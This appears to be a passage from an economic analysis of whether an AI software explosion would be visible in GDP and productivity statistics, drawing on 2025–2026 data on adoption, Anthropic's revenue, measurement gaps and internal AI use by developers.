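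Better AI may do little about other causes of delay. A hospital may need a regulator's approval before an AI can prescribe drugs, however good the AI is. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption might lead companies to keep employing people in research that AI could do equally well at the same cost. They also warn that political opposition could stop an acceleration that is technically possible. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

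Shorter delays would make growth much faster. If a tenfold gain took five years to spread instead of 20, average growth would be 63 per cent a year instead of 16. Anyone who argues that slow adoption will keep growth bounded therefore has to explain why AI that can do most jobs would be so bad at helping businesses adopt it.

### AI that developers keep to themselves

A developer could also lengthen the delay by not selling its best systems. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use new systems internally first, and that they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Current reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. Released systems may also have few users. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations in November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s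 Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Output would then hardly change during an explosion. Statisticians count a company's own research as investment, but value it by what the company spent. With a fixed stock of chips, the developer's spending would be much the same whether its software became three times or a thousand times as efficient. This small change in GDP would accurately reflect current production, because nobody outside the company would have received anything yet.

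Anthropic's accounts suggest how long a developer could afford this. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion a year at that rate. Observer reports that $70.7 billion was due over the following year on the company's leases and purchase commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A company with such bills can't stop selling for long, but Anthropic also expected to raise about $84.6 billion by selling shares, enough to cover those payments for a year without any customers. Investors might object, but if the software explosion lasted only a year, a shortage of money wouldn't necessarily force the company to release its results before it ended.

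### What GDP misses or records late

GDP adds up what people pay for, so it largely leaves out free services. If a student stops paying a tutor and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by the tutor's fee, even if the student learns just as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *What is generative AI worth?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used online experiments to measure how much money people would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. The chatbots' value to users was well above the revenue of the companies that provide them.

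New goods cause a different problem, because statisticians have no price from before a product went on sale to compare with its first price. For example, no amount of money could buy a vaccine against a disease before the first effective one was available. Price statistics that start with the vaccine's first price miss the gain from having a vaccine at all.

Statisticians also have to separate changes in quality from changes in price. If an AI subscription still costs $20 a month but now does twice as much work, its price per unit of work has halved and output has doubled. Statisticians who treat it as the same product will record no change. Similarly, if companies spend 5 per cent more on software while its quality-adjusted price falls by 10 per cent, they have bought about 17 per cent more software, but without the price adjustment the figures would show only 5 per cent more.

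Such price estimates can noticeably change the headline growth figure. On 25 November 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of American growth in the third quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the revision to investment, which was based mainly on new data on software prices. Both growth figures are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the revision changed the quarter's output by only about 0.2 per cent.

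GDP can also leave out gains from AI used inside a firm. If a lawyer uses AI to draft the same contracts in half the time and goes home early, output doesn't rise, although she is better off. If a bank uses AI to write its own software at a tenth of the previous cost, measured investment may fall, because statisticians usually value such software by the cost of writing it. The gain appears in GDP later if the bank uses the saved time or money to produce something else.

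Finally, statistics take time to publish. The Rio Times gives 23 December 2026 as the date for the third estimate of growth from July to September. A software explosion that began on 1 July and lasted five months would have ended before that estimate, covering its first three months, came out. That delay is short compared with years of slow adoption.

### How much acceleration the statistics could hide

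Mismeasurement distorts the growth rate only if the error, as a share of output, changes over time. If statisticians missed a tenth of output every year, they would understate its level by a tenth but still get the growth rate right. For mismeasurement to hide an acceleration, the share they miss would have to rise each year. The table shows how much of the economy they would be missing if true growth matched the rates on the left while official growth stayed at 3 per cent.

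| True growth | Share of output missed after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 6% | 28% | 48% |
| 30% | 21% | 69% | 90% |

The statistics could plausibly miss a rise in growth from 3 to 4 per cent for several years. Suppose people worldwide gained $500 billion a year from AI services they didn't pay for, which is more than seven times Anthropic's recent annualised revenue. That would be about 0.4 per cent of world output. If the whole gain had arrived in 2026, counting it would have raised that year's growth by 0.4 percentage points.

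Explosive growth would be much harder to hide. After five years, more than two thirds of the economy would be missing from the accounts. If this growth included more houses, cars and power stations, people would see them, and tax offices and electricity companies would record them. Statisticians can also measure growth by adding up the incomes that people and businesses earn. By that method, the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as the revised GDP figure. But this method can't capture the value of free services, since nobody earns it as income. Nordhaus looked for hidden productivity growth in older American data and didn't find it.

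If nearly all the gains came as free digital services, the statistics could in principle miss very large benefits. A person might have an excellent free doctor, teacher and companion while measured output grew by 3 per cent. Whether this counts as bounded economic growth depends on whether "growth" means measured GDP or the value of everything people receive.

### Capabilities, growth and adoption in 2025 and 2026

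The capability figures come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the productivity figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The International Monetary Fund's estimates and forecasts come from The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and the figure for American growth in 2025 comes from MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026).

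*Firm data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of executives on AI's effect on businesses, and Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development, and *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan School of Management, September 2026) describes their results. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports the Census Bureau's figures on AI use.

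| Evidence | Period or date | How it was obtained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities | 2024 to 2026 | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Up 14 to 15 points a year |
| World output | 2025 and 2026 | Estimate for 2025, forecast for 2026 | Up 3.5% and 3.1% |
| American output | 2025 and 2026 | Official figure for 2025, forecast for 2026 | Up 2.1% and 2.3% |
| American output per hour worked | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Official statistics for businesses outside farming | Up 2.1% |
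| Effects that firms notice | The three years before a 2026 publication | Survey of over 5,000 executives | 9 in 10 report no effect on productivity or employment |
| Software development | Published September 2026 | Comparison of coding activity with releases | Activity up by as much as 180%, releases by 30% |
| American firms using AI | Eight months, reported in August 2026 | Census Bureau survey question | From 18% to 22% |
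| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Company prospectus | From $1.38 billion to about $17 billion |

Fast growth in AI capabilities has so far coexisted with ordinary economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues equate 14 points on the index with about 8.6 times as much effective compute, and 15 points with about ten times. If AI accounted for all the world's growth in 2026, its pass-through would be only about 0.014, treating any gain in effective compute like a gain in software. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would raise output by about 10 per cent. This rough upper limit could be too low if something else was holding output down, and the IMF's economists think the AI boom offset some of the damage from higher oil and gas prices in 2026.

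The American growth rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter is weak evidence that an acceleration has begun, because quarterly growth often swings this much. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports growth of 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the fourth. The growth forecast for 2026 was close to the 2025 figure, though it was made before the third-quarter results.

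Productivity gives slightly more reason to suspect a change. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The later period includes the pandemic and several years before companies used AI widely, so AI can't explain the whole difference. Workers' share of output also fell to 53 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus found capital's share rising in data up to about 2015, so the shift from labour to capital began before today's AI.

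Some of AI's contribution to growth comes from building its infrastructure. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping world growth near 3 per cent. Building a data centre adds to output immediately, even if its AI never does anything useful. Growth in 2026 may therefore reflect spending on AI more than what businesses gain from using it.

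### From AI use to finished work

On average, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which implies about 0.6 per cent less labour. If effective compute kept growing at its recent pace, pass-through over those three years would be only about 0.001. However, executives may not know how much their staff use AI, and they may have based their answers on systems much weaker than those that arrive later.

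In software development, much of the extra coding never reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that downloads didn't rise in step with the increase in coding. A programmer who writes code faster still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. But counting releases may understate the gain if each release contains more or better features.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how misleading measures of activity can be. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Few, if any, people would say the engineers achieve 45 times as much. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and these self-reported estimates may also be too high.

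The Census Bureau's figures suggest that adoption is still at an early stage. If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five years to get from 22 to 50 per cent. The share is also a poor measure of how much each firm uses AI, because a café that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts the same as a software company that has handed most of its programming to AI.

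### Why the record doesn't settle the larger question

Nobody has yet observed how an economy responds to a software explosion. Chan and colleagues describe recent AI progress as "rapid but largely steady", and estimates suggest that the feedback from AI to AI research hasn't been strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The record of 2025 and 2026 therefore shows only that capabilities can grow fast without transforming the economy within a couple of years.

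AI research is still only partly automated. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. They also mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. If the tasks left to people are weak links, automating them could have a much larger effect than automating the first 26 per cent.

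Both sides of the debate would also have expected ordinary growth in 2026. Consider someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause explosive growth. They might give ordinary growth in 2026 a 90 per cent probability if AI will eventually have that effect, because adoption takes time, and 99 per cent if it won't. Seeing ordinary growth should then lower their 20 per cent only to about 18.5 per cent. It would be much stronger evidence against a prediction of explosive growth by 2026.

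AI revenue is still too small to have much effect on world growth. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is about 0.06 per cent of that. Even if all its revenue growth over the previous year were new output, it would have added only about 0.05 percentage points to world growth. The true figure is probably lower, because many customers are businesses. When a law firm buys AI to draft contracts, the payment is part of the cost of its legal services, so counting both in full would count the AI twice. If other AI developers together earned three times as much as Anthropic, the industry's revenue would still be less than a quarter of a per cent of world output.

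That could change quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to nearly $10 trillion a year by the autumn of 2028, or about 8 per cent of current world output. But growth has already slowed, from 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 1.5-fold between the second and third. At the slower pace, revenue would reach about $1.5 trillion a year by the same date, or 1.3 per cent of current world output. AI spending on that scale should be visible in national statistics, and economists could then check whether customers were producing more or had only moved their spending from other suppliers.
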